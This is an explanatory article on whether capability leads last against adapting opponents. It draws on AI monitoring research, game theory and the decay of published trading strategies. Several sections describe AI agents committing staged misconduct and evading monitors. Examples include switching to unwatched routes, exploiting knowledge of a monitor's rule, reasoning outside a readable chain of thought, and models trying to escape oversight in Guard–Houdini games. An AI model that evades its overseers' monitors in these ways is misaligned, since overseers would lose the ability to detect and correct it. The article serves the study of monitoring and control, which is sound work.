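# Do capability advantages persist when AI systems compete against adapting AI opponents?

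## What it means for a lead to persist, and how to measure it

A capability advantage, or lead, is the margin by which one system outperforms another in a contest, at a stated time and against stated opponents. AI systems now compete when they monitor other models for misconduct, defend networks against automated attack, trade against each other and play games. Developers often retrain the opposing systems, and some opponents adapt to the system they face, so a lead measured one month may have shrunk by the next. In security, researchers still debate whether attackers or defenders hold the net advantage (Schroeder de Witt, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

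Suppose that in January a company deploys a model to monitor its AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this arrangement as typical of current practice, with one frontier agent reviewing the actions of another and the reasoning text that agent writes while planning them. At deployment, the monitor catches 90 of every 100 staged cases of misconduct, while the monitor it replaced catches 60. The developer retrains the agents over the next months, and in July the same monitor, unchanged, catches 75.

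*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured losses of this sort in a simpler kind of monitor. Duan trained small classifiers on the internal activations of two open-weight language models to flag content such as harmful requests and personal information, then froze the classifiers and altered the models in twelve ways. A big drop meant a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores or runs a model at lower numerical precision, did so in only 1% to 3%. The experiment included no adversary trying to evade the classifiers. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any newly labelled examples, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair in the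 part of the study that tested it. The models had only about 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to frontier systems.

### Three questions about one lead

A strategy's edge is the extra payoff it earns over its rivals. The January monitor's fall from 90 to 75 therefore doesn't show whether it has lost its edge, because that also depends on how its rivals do against the July agents. If the old monitor still catches 60, the edge has halved from 30 points to 15. If the old monitor now catches only 45, the edge is still 30 points, and both monitors catch 15 fewer than before.

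The company can keep its lead even after its January strategy decays, for example by releasing a new monitor in July that catches 90 again. An outsider who tracked only the strategy would wrongly conclude that the company was losing its lead. Some trading firms operate this way for years, replacing each strategy when it stops making money.

The absolute level of protection can move independently of both. A company may be ahead of every competitor and still miss more misconduct than it did last year, because the agents have improved faster than all of the companies. Protection can also improve while attackers still succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that every AI system the institute tested was open to some form of bypass. Yet the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose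 from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Measuring only whether attackers eventually got through would miss this improvement.

### How a lead disappears

Rivals can copy the winning strategy. Such imitation takes the edge to zero, since everyone now has the same thing, but it need not reduce what the strategy achieves. If every company adopts the January monitor, its inventor loses its distinction and agents everywhere face a better monitor. (Markets are less forgiving, because traders who copy a strategy compete for the same limited profit.)

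A counter-move is a reply opponents find that defeats the strategy. It can do more harm than imitation because it can push the edge below zero. Agents that have learned to evade one particular monitor, for example, may be easier to catch with its cruder predecessor. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this damage has a limit. The value of the game is the average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The limit is the strategy's exploitability, which is how far its payoff falls below that value against the best reply.

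Leads also vanish when the environment changes, even without an opponent. Duan's frozen classifiers, for example, lost performance when the models were updated. Classifiers he retrained on the updated models recovered most of that loss, which suggests that the signal was still present but had moved to where the old classifiers didn't detect it.

Finally, a lead can disappear because the opponent becomes more capable in general. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They work less well if the model can reason without writing or can control what the writing reveals. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a written chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could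 increase control over the chain's content. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, from UK AISI's pre-release testing of frontier models, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated.

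A tester can partly separate these causes by running several monitors on the same July agents. General capability gains should weaken all the monitors, while a counter-move aimed at one should weaken that one most. But an uneven pattern does not prove evasion, because ordinary retraining also affects monitors unevenly. In Duan's experiments, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for classifiers that looked for personal information and 8% for those that tracked whether a model would refuse a request.

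### Who adapts in a test

An adaptive opponent changes its strategy in response to the system it faces. A frozen system receives no updates while its opponents adapt to it. Experiments differ in which side can adapt, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether leads last comes from comparing results without accounting for this difference.

In some tests neither side adapts. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had fixed language models play games in which one model, the "Guard", tries to stop another, the "Houdini", from escaping oversight. They paired models of many strengths and recorded which won. The results show a lead at one moment, but not what a losing Houdini would do after studying the Guard that beat it.

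Other tests let only one side adapt. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an AI controller committed 12 violations per run without a monitor. When it had access to the monitor's exact rule, it committed 4.71 under a fixed monitor and 3.81 under a "mixture" monitor, so both monitors still prevented most violations. One-sided tests put the system that doesn't adapt at a disadvantage, because in practice its owner would respond. They can also overstate how well that system holds up if the simulated opponent searches less widely or for less time than a real one would.

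Coevolution occurs when both sides adapt repeatedly. Schroeder de Witt describes security research that develops attack and defence policies together through self-play, which means training a system against copies of itself, its past versions or trained rivals. This comes closest to real competition, but the outcome depends on how fast each side learns and how much computing power it has, as well as on who was ahead at the start. If a defender wins with ten times the attacker's training budget, the result does not show that it would win with an equal one.

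### Ratings and success rates

The Elo rating, which began in chess, is a skill scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. For two players separated by a given gap, the weaker one's expected score is

1/(1+10^(gap/400)).

The weaker side is expected to win 50% of contests when there is no rating gap, 24% when the gap is 200 points, and 1/11, or about 9%, when it is 400 points. (In games that allow draws, a draw counts as half a win.) A 400-point lead is large in chess, but a monitor with that lead would still lose one contest in eleven, which may be far too many if a single loss does serious harm.

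Engels and colleagues used this formula for Guards and Houdinis. They gave each model a general rating, which measures broad competence, and a separate rating for each game. A model's game rating may not rise with its general rating. In their debate game, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. A 400-point gap in general ability therefore does not imply that the weaker side has a 9% chance of winning any particular contest.

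Elo ratings also work well only when results are roughly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. If C usually beats A instead, no single number per player can represent all three results. Adaptation makes this problem worse, because an opponent trained against one system may reliably beat it but lose to everyone else, and its overall rating would not predict that win.

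For attacks on AI systems, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if they involve the same kinds of goal, the same conditions for the attacker and the same standard of success, and if the judge that scores the results applies that standard accurately. The paper likens a mismatch to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

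The way testers count repeated attempts can outweigh every other influence on an attack's measured success rate. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. The success rate is then 5% with one attempt per goal, but 64% with twenty attempts if any success counts. A study of whether a defence has decayed between January and July should therefore use the same goals, judge and number of attempts in both months, and change only the attacker's strategy.

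### Half-life and the timing of updates

The half-life of an edge is the time it takes to fall to half its starting size. In the monitoring example, if the old monitor still catches 60 cases in July, the edge has fallen from 30 points to 15 in six months, so its half-life is six months.

If the edge decays exponentially with half-life h, the share left after time t is 2^(−t/h). Now let the owner update the system at regular intervals of length T, each time restoring the edge in full. Averaging the decay curve over one interval gives the share of the edge that the owner holds over the long run:

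(1 − 2^(−T/h)) / ((T/h) × ln 2).

| Time between updates | Average share of edge kept | Share left just before an update | Average edge in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/2 (3 months) | 85% | 71% | 25 points |
| h (6 months) | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| 3h (18 months) | 42% | 12.5% | 13 points |

Faster updating has diminishing returns. Updating every six months instead of every eighteen triples the work and adds 30 percentage points to the average share. Doubling the pace from there, to one update every three months, adds another 13 points.

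The calculation assumes that updates are instant and always succeed, and that the half-life never changes. The half-life would shorten if opponents got better at finding counter-moves. If it fell from six months to two while the company still updated every six months, the company would drop from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. The calculation also assumes that the whole edge decays towards zero, but part of it may depend on something that opponents cannot copy or counter. If 40% of the edge were permanent, updating once per half-life would keep 83% of the edge on average.

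An opponent who can choose when to attack will wait until just before the next update, so the third column of the table is more relevant than the average. Some edges also disappear suddenly. A defence may work perfectly until someone finds the counter-move, then fail completely the next day. If such failures occur at a constant rate, the same formula holds for the average of many defences, but any single defence has either its full edge or none.

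### The Red Queen effect

An owner can improve its system with every scheduled update and still gain no ground, because the opponents are improving too. This is the Red Queen effect, in which all sides keep improving but their relative standing stays the same. It is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one must run hard just to stay in place. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used the name in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a given group, the chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long a species or family had already lasted, as though long survival brought no lasting advantage. He proposed that the environment of each species consists largely of other species, which are evolving too. In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), Van Valen gave the example of a forest, where the light that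 one plant uses is lost to all the others, so one species' gain equals the combined loss of those it interacts with. Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, added that the trees grow ever taller and use far more resources to gather the same sunlight on average. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, found support for such coevolution in natural conflicts between species, but how widely it applies is disputed. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, studied a simple three-species game and found that every species adapted continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. The magazine Nautilus also reported that University of Zurich researchers had refuted the extinction pattern for sharks and rays.

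When both sides adapt, a steady win rate is ambiguous. Two sides that each win half their contests all year may have stayed the same or may both have improved greatly. Testers can tell these cases apart by keeping frozen copies of earlier opponents and running the current systems against them. They need copies from several dates, because in a cyclic contest a system can beat last month's opponent but lose to last year's.

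## What game theory says about leads that survive adaptation

Game theory can separate the part of a lead that an adapting opponent can take away from the part it can't. For example, in a small monitoring game, an AI agent can misbehave by one of two routes, such as the files it edits or the messages it sends. The monitor can watch only one route closely, and it catches 90% of misconduct there. It skims the other route and catches 30%. The game is zero-sum because the monitor tries to maximize the catch rate and the agent tries to minimize it.

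| Catch rate | Agent uses route A | Agent uses route B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor watches A | 90% | 30% |
| Monitor watches B | 30% | 90% |

If the agent has always used route A and the monitor always watches A, the monitor catches 90% of attempts until the agent switches to route B, and 30% after that. If the monitor instead tosses a fair coin each time to choose which route to watch, it catches (90 + 30)/2 = 60% of attempts on either route, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

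### The value of the game

The monitor cannot guarantee more than 60%, because the agent can toss a coin too. Against an agent that splits its misconduct evenly, the monitor catches 60% wherever it looks. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two sides' guarantees always meet like this in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, as long as both players may randomise. If p is the monitor's mix of options, q is the agent's mix and u(p, q) is the average catch rate, then

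max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q).

By the minimax theorem, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest average the opponent can hold that player to. This number is the value of the game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains why sophisticated players who meet repeatedly should end up at this value. A player who averages less can switch to the strategy that guarantees it. If the player averages more, the opponent can switch to the strategy that holds the player down to it.

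If the developer improves the monitor so that it catches 99% on the watched route, its catch rate against an agent that never adapts rises by nine points. The guaranteed rate rises by only half as much, to 64.5%. A rival developer's monitor that catches 95% on the watched route and 50% on the other guarantees 72.5%.

| Monitor (watched / other route) | Fixed watch, before the agent switches | Fixed watch, after the switch | Equal random watching |
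|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 99% / 30% | 99% | 30% | 64.5% |
| 95% / 50% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

In a test against agents that stay on the watched route, the 99% monitor would score four points higher than its rival, but once the agents adapt and both monitors choose which route to watch at random, it scores eight points lower. Improving detection on only one route helps even less. If the original monitor reaches 99% only when it watches A, the value of the game rises from 60% to about 62.1%. The monitor then does best by watching A slightly less often than B, about 47% of the time, because the agent already has more reason to avoid A.

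Only the gain in guaranteed value is safe from adaptation. The rest of a lead lasts until the opponent finds its best reply, which may take a long time. Freund and Schapire (1996) point out in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that a real opponent may not be fully adversarial, in which case a player who assumes the worst misses possible gains.

### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls below the game's value when the opponent plays its best reply. For the original monitor, this is 60 − 30 = 30 points if it always watches A and zero if it chooses by tossing a fair coin. If it watches A 70% of the time, it catches 72% on A and 48% on B. It scores 12 points above the value while the agent keeps to its old habit, but could fall 12 points below it once the agent adapts. A better detector can be more exploitable. With the 99% monitor, always watching A has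 an exploitability of 34.5 points.

Head-to-head results can hide this weakness. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, looked for it in programs that played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In that year's main computer poker competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) They then built an opponent that could query a program's strategy, infer which cards it probably held, and pick the action that looked best one step ahead. All four competition programs they tested, including the second- and third-placed ones from 2016, lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to it. Folding every hand immediately would have lost only 0.75.

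The least exploitable of the four programs had lost its competition match to one of the others, so their ranking in direct play did not predict which would lose least to an opponent built to beat it. The test gave that opponent full access to each program's strategy, which a real rival would seldom have.

### What moving second is worth

In the two-route game, whether moving second is an advantage depends on what the second player sees. An agent that learns the monitor's policy, "toss a fair coin", gains nothing, and the minimax theorem extends this to every finite zero-sum game. If the agent also sees how each toss lands, it will always take the unwatched route, and the catch rate drops to 30%. Conitzer likewise distinguishes committing to a random mixture from letting the rival see the resulting choice.

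Seeing the toss therefore lowers the agent's chance of being caught by 30 percentage points. Against the 95%/50% monitor, the reduction would be only 22.5 points, so broad coverage also limits the damage from a leak. If the agent gets a tip that is right three times out of four, the original monitor catches 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45%, a reduction of 15 points. Advance information also helps the monitor, which catches 90% if it knows the agent's route.

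A frozen classifier with a fixed threshold is like the monitor that always watches A. It makes the same decision on the same input every time, so anyone who can query it freely can learn before acting what it will flag.

Hiding the policy itself can help for a while. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) models a second mover who must infer the first mover's mixed strategy from N of its past plays. In a zero-sum example, the first mover earned more than it would have under full observation, but the gain shrank exponentially as N grew. How long the advantage lasts therefore depends on how quickly opponents collect observations.

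### A defender that keeps learning

A defender can approach the value of the game without working out the right mixture in advance. The Hedge algorithm starts with equal weights on n options and, in each round, plays each option with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate and the loss is what the defender would have lost by playing that option in that round. Options that do badly become less likely to be played, but their probability never reaches zero.

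Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, a university lecture, derives the guarantee. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η = √(8 ln n / T), then over T rounds the average shortfall against the best fixed option in hindsight is at most

√(ln n / (2T)).

For ten options and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 3.4 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of rounds would halve it, while increasing the options to 1,000 would raise it only to 5.9 points, because the bound depends on n only through its logarithm. The bound holds for every possible sequence of losses, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no other algorithm can improve on its rate.

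In the two-route game, the bound for 1,000 rounds is 1.9 points. The agent must use one of the routes at least half the time, so a monitor that had always watched that route would have caught at least 60%. A learning monitor therefore averages at least 58.1%. If the agent never leaves route A, the same monitor comes within 1.9 points of 90%. It gains most of what it could against a careless opponent and keeps nearly all of the guarantee against a clever one, which neither the fixed watch nor the coin toss can do.

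The monitor can still be slow to respond. With the learning rate from the formula, a monitor that has seen the agent use A for 50 rounds watches A about 90% of the time. If the agent then switches to B, the monitor needs another 50 rounds to return to watching A and B equally. The bound already includes these losses, but the monitor would look bad if judged on those rounds alone.

Three of the assumptions cause trouble for real defenders:

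- **The options are known and fixed.** *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) extends the method to a set that grows over time. Someone still has to invent each new defence before the algorithm can give it any weight.
- **The defender sees what every option would have achieved.** A monitor that watched A doesn't find out what it would have caught by watching B. When a learner sees only the result of the option it chose, the order of the bound grows by a factor of √n, as *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) sets out. For ten options that is roughly threefold, constants aside. Many monitors have less feedback still, because nobody ever tells them about the misconduct they missed.
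- **Losses have a known limit.** The shortfall scales with the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is as costly as 1,000 routine misses, 3.4% of the range is 34 routine misses per round, and the guarantee is of little use.

The best fixed option in hindsight can be a misleading benchmark when the opponent adapts. Suppose the agent used route B in most rounds because the monitor kept watching A. In hindsight, always watching B looks excellent, but the agent would have moved if the monitor had tried it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret, the usual measure based on this benchmark, loses much of its meaning against an opponent that reacts. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's results with those a fixed option would have achieved if the opponent had responded to it. *Minimax-Optimal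 Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for games in which players see only part of the situation.

By this stricter measure, no learner that sees only its own results can guarantee anything useful against an opponent with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this by constructing an opponent whose treatment of the learner depends permanently on the learner's first move. Ordinary regret in that game is zero because no later choice makes any difference, yet a different first move would have avoided every loss. An intruder who gets in on the first day and is never removed would create a similar situation.

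If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can hold each choice for longer than that memory lasts, so that the results reflect the opponent's reaction. This slows learning. When the learner chooses from a fixed list of options, the average shortfall falls with the cube root of the number of rounds instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. In a repeated zero-sum game like the two-route one, the guarantee relative to the value still holds against an adapting opponent, because Freund and Schapire proved it even for opponents who know the learner's current mixture before they move.

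### Why two learners can circle for ever

If the agent learns as well, the two sides may never settle. The monitor starts to favour A, so the agent drifts to B. The monitor follows, and the agent drifts back. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this cycle can go on indefinitely. They studied a family of learning rules, including Hedge, in which each player favours the options with the best cumulative payoff and a penalty term keeps the player's probabilities spread across the options. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

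The proof combines two facts about the players' running totals of payoffs. The learning process preserves volume, so a set of different starting points can never shrink to a single end point. A certain measure of the players' distance from equilibrium also stays constant, so they orbit the equilibrium without approaching it or escaping. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) identifies this distance with the energy of a physical system, which stays constant when there is no friction.

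Their averages still settle. Each learner does nearly as well as its best fixed option, and Koehler shows that when both sides of a zero-sum game do at least this well, their average mixtures must be close to an equilibrium. Over the long run in the two-route game, both sides use each route half the time, and the catch rate averages 60%.

With one common choice of penalty, the path in this game is a circle. If both sides' use of route A swings between 20% and 80%, the catch rate swings between about 55% and 65%, peaking twice on each lap. An evaluator who tested the monitor at a peak and again at the next trough would report that adaptation had lowered its catch rate by ten percentage points. A third test might show a full recovery. Neither side would have become better or worse, so an evaluator needs to test over several laps before concluding that a lead has decayed.

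The theorem covers only this family of rules and describes learning in continuous time, an idealisation of many small updates. The outcome also depends on the game. If the only equilibrium has each side making one fixed choice, the learners converge to it. In intermediate cases, they abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest.

### Skill and cycles

In the two-route game, neither route is better, so the outcome depends entirely on counter-moves. Most contests also reward general skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any two-player zero-sum contest in which both sides choose from the same set of strategies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each system has a rating, and its margin over an opponent is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic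 part, each system's wins and losses cancel out across the population.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the split to the training of language models on human preferences, defines a system's rating as its average margin against the whole population and treats the remainder as cyclic. Suppose A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 30, and A and C are level. If each system's margin against itself counts as zero, the ratings are +10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. Ratings alone would put A ahead of B by 10, B ahead of C by 10, and A ahead of C by 20. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 points.

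Two-thirds of A's lead over B is therefore cyclic. If B's owner switches to C's strategy, A's lead vanishes, even though C has the lowest rating of the three. The ratings also depend on who else is in the field, so the top system on a leaderboard can change even when no system has been modified. For example, adding three more copies of C moves B to the top with +15 and drops A to +5, although A still beats B by 30.

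Self-play works well when the transitive part of a game dominates, because a system that beats its previous version will usually beat the earlier ones too. In a cyclic game, each new version can beat the last without the series getting any stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that when testers judge a lead from a limited set of opponents, a system that seems inferior may belong to a cycle they have only partly observed, just as someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better.

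*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles become less important as systems improve in the games people play for enjoyment. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, such a game is shaped like a spinning top. There are few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, and many mediocre styles that beat one another in circles.

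The argument includes a proof that very long cycles exist. In Go, players can use their early stones to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No serious player would use these strategies, and the proof doesn't establish that cycles narrow towards the top.

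Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, most of them with about 1,000 sampled players each. They varied how far ahead the players searched and included some players that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of the whole set, put the strategies it used into a top group, removed them and repeated the process on the remainder. Large groups indicate a lot of cycling. The groups were largest at middling strength and smaller among stronger and weaker players. In Go on a 3×3 board, however, even the strongest players needed some variety of styles.

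The result suggests that a large lead in general skill can survive adaptation. However, the researchers sampled most of their players from standard search methods and did not train new ones to defeat the strongest, so they could have missed rare counter-strategies. Trained opponents have since beaten superhuman Go programs, and researchers have measured cycles among programs evolved to fight each other in the game Core War.

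The pattern also failed in some games. In Colonel Blotto, where each player divides a limited force among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased. A defender who divides limited attention among many routes faces a problem more like Blotto than chess, so greater skill on both sides may not make counter-moves rarer.

### Where the guarantees run out

The value of a game depends on the list of allowed strategies, and opponents can add to the list. Suppose the agent discovers a third route that the monitor can watch as well as the others. Until the monitor adjusts, it catches only 30% there. Its best response is to watch each route a third of the time, which guarantees (90 + 30 + 30)/3 = 50%, ten points less than before. With k such routes, a monitor that catches a share w on the watched route and u on the others can guarantee

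(w + (k − 1)u) / k.

As k grows, the guarantee falls towards u. With three routes, it drops to 53% for the 99%/30% monitor and 65% for the 95%/50% one, so the gap between them widens from 8 points to 12. If opponents keep finding new routes, the lasting lead depends mostly on performance on the routes nobody is watching closely. If the monitor cannot see a route at all, the guarantee drops to zero. The minimax theorem cannot be used to estimate how soon an opponent will find such a route, so a half-life has to be measured.

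Many real contests are not zero-sum. For example, a false alarm hurts the company that runs a monitor but may not benefit the agent being monitored. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes its security games as generally not zero-sum. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that general-sum games, which need not be zero-sum, have no value in the minimax sense. A player can still work out the worst an opponent could do to it, but the opponent may have no reason to do it.

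Moving first can then be an advantage. In an example from Conitzer, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right:

| Payoffs (first player, second player) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose at the same time, the first always does better with Up, so the second chooses Left and each gets 1. If the first player can publicly commit to Down, the second chooses Right and the first gets 2. Publicly committing to play Down 51% of the time and Up 49% raises the first player's average to 2.49.

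The best commitment, an exact half-and-half split, earns the first player 2.5 only if the second player chooses Right. The second player is indifferent between Left and Right, and Left would leave the first player with 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this is typical. If the first player's payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the best commitment either involves no randomising or leaves the second player an equally good reply that hurts the first. In this example, the first player can remove that risk by giving up 0.01 points.

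Learning is also riskier in such games. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked what a player can gain from knowing that its opponent uses a learning algorithm. In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, the player can gain nothing beyond the game's value in the long run. In some other games, where the learner has three or more options, a player who anticipates a Hedge-type learner can earn more in every round than the best public commitment would bring. Algorithms with no swap regret, a stricter standard, prevent this. For each option they use, they do nearly as well as if they had played the best single alternative in every round where they chose that option.

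Even in a zero-sum game with a known list of strategies, finding the one with a guaranteed result may be infeasible. A computer can solve the game efficiently from the full table of payoffs, as Conitzer explains, but the table is usually far too big. Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of distinct strategies in tic-tac-toe above 10^567. More compact methods essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, using over 900 years of processor time. That game has about 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit version can have more than 10^160.

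A developer who can't compute a program's exploitability can still search for attacks. A successful attack shows that the exploitability is at least the amount the attack wins, but a failed search puts no upper limit on it. Lisý and Bowling found this when they tested a fifth poker program. When they restricted their simple attack method to a few bet sizes, it lost to the program by 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a perfect opponent with the same bet sizes would have won by 0.09. When the method could use 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won by 2.4 big blinds per hand.

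## How fast trading strategies lose their returns

Financial markets provide a long record of what happens to an advantage once rivals learn about it. Researchers have published hundreds of trading rules, and stock prices show what each rule would have earned before and after publication. The typical rule lost about half its return after publication. It is harder to establish how much of that loss came from competitors, because part of the original return may have been luck.

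### Alpha, the Sharpe ratio and the limits of competition

Most of these rules rank stocks by some characteristic, such as how much their price rose over the past year. A long-short portfolio buys the stocks at the favourable end of the ranking and shorts those at the other end, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the whole market falls by 10%, gains on the shorted stocks roughly cancel losses on the purchased ones, so the return mostly reflects the difference in performance between the two groups.

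The two sides seldom cancel exactly, so researchers estimate how much of the return came from the market:

strategy return = α + β × market return + noise.

Beta (β) measures how strongly a strategy's returns move with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that the market doesn't explain. If the market earned 6% more than cash and a strategy with a beta of 0.5 earned 8% more than cash, the market explains 3 percentage points of the strategy's return (0.5 × 6) and the other 5 are alpha. Alpha is the closest financial equivalent of an edge over rivals, but it compares the strategy with a market index instead of with the rivals themselves.

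The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return, which traders call volatility. An average of 7% a year with a volatility of 10% gives a ratio of 0.7. A trader can double both numbers by borrowing without changing the ratio, so the ratio compares strategies more fairly than the return alone.

Traders who learn that a stock is underpriced buy it, which raises the price until little profit remains. But Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that competition cannot eliminate all such profit, because finding mispriced stocks costs money. If the profit disappeared altogether, funds would stop paying for research and the mispricing would return. Suppose research costs each fund $2 million a year, and the funds that do it share $12 million of trading profit. Six funds would break even and a seventh would lose money, so entry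 stops at six. Some return before costs therefore has to survive, even if the funds that earn it end up no richer than investors who do no research.

### What happened to 97 published predictors

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For most predictors, they bought the best-ranked fifth of stocks and sold short the worst-ranked fifth. They compared three periods: the years the original study covered (27 years on average), the gap between the end of its data and its publication (just under five years), and the time from publication to 2013 (13 years).

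In the original periods, the average return was 0.582% a month, or about 7% a year. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, the monthly return was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower in the gap before publication and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

The gap between the end of the original data and publication helps to separate luck from competition. Luck in the data stops raising returns as soon as the data end, while most traders learn of a predictor only when it is published. The 26% fall in returns during the gap is therefore the most that luck can explain, and part of it may come from traders who saw early drafts. That leaves at least 58 − 26 = 32 percentage points of the fall after publication to be explained by traders acting on the published finding.

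The standard error of the 58% estimate implies a wide 95% range, from roughly 28% to 88%. Statistical tests still reject both the hypothesis that returns were the same in the gap as after publication and the hypothesis that they vanished completely. A general decline in trading profits doesn't explain the result. When McLean and Pontiff removed everything that affected all the predictors in the same month, the fall after publication was still 53%.

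Trading records also suggest that investors copied the strategies. In the original periods, short sellers had borrowed a slightly larger portion of the shares of companies the predictors ranked badly than of those they ranked well, a difference of 0.143 percentage points. After publication, this difference grew by 0.315 percentage points. A predictor's returns also tended to move with those of other unpublished predictors before publication and with those of published predictors afterwards, as one would expect if the same funds were trading all the published ones.

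In another of the regressions, predictors with higher and lower original returns both lost roughly 55% of those returns after publication. A predictor that had earned 1% a month lost about 0.55 percentage points, and one that had earned 0.5% lost about 0.28.

The decay did not follow a smooth curve:

| Time since publication | Fall in monthly return (percentage points) | Share of original return left |
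|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | just over 0.20 | about 65% |
| Year 3 | 0.408 | 30% |
| Year 4 | 0.433 | 26% |
| Year 5 | 0.205 | 65% |
| After year 5 | 0.339 | 42% |

Each single-year figure is based on limited data, so the rebound in year 5 may be noise. The last row covers a much longer period, and returns there do not appear to be heading to zero. McLean and Pontiff did not estimate a half-life and knew of no theory that predicts the shape of the decay.

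### Edges that cost too much to remove

Trading costs can preserve part of a mispricing indefinitely. If a stock is 1% too cheap and buying and selling it costs 0.7%, traders will buy until the gap narrows to 0.7% and then stop. The remaining mispricing shows up as a return in a study that ignores costs, but nobody can profit from it.

McLean and Pontiff found that, across their predictors, returns after publication were higher where trading was more costly or risky. They ranked the portfolios by company size, the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume, whether the companies paid dividends, and idiosyncratic risk, which is the part of a stock's movement that its industry doesn't explain. Traders can't hedge idiosyncratic risk by selling shares in similar companies, so it limits how much they will stake on one mispriced stock. The pattern held for all five measures and for an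 index that combined them, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six.

The 42% of returns left after year 5 overstates what an investor could have kept, because the strategies whose returns lasted were disproportionately the ones that were expensive to use.

### Edges that were never there

A researcher who tests 1,000 worthless trading rules at the usual 5% significance level will find about 50 that seem to work. This is overfitting, in which a rule matches chance patterns in the data used to choose it. When such a rule stops working, its failure is not evidence of how quickly competitors adapt, because the rule never had an edge for them to take.

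Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, compared overfitting and arbitrage, the trading that removes a mispricing, as explanations for this decay. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and kept the 60 with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original data. After publication, the ratios fell by 43% on average. They then looked for features that could have predicted which strategies would lose most.

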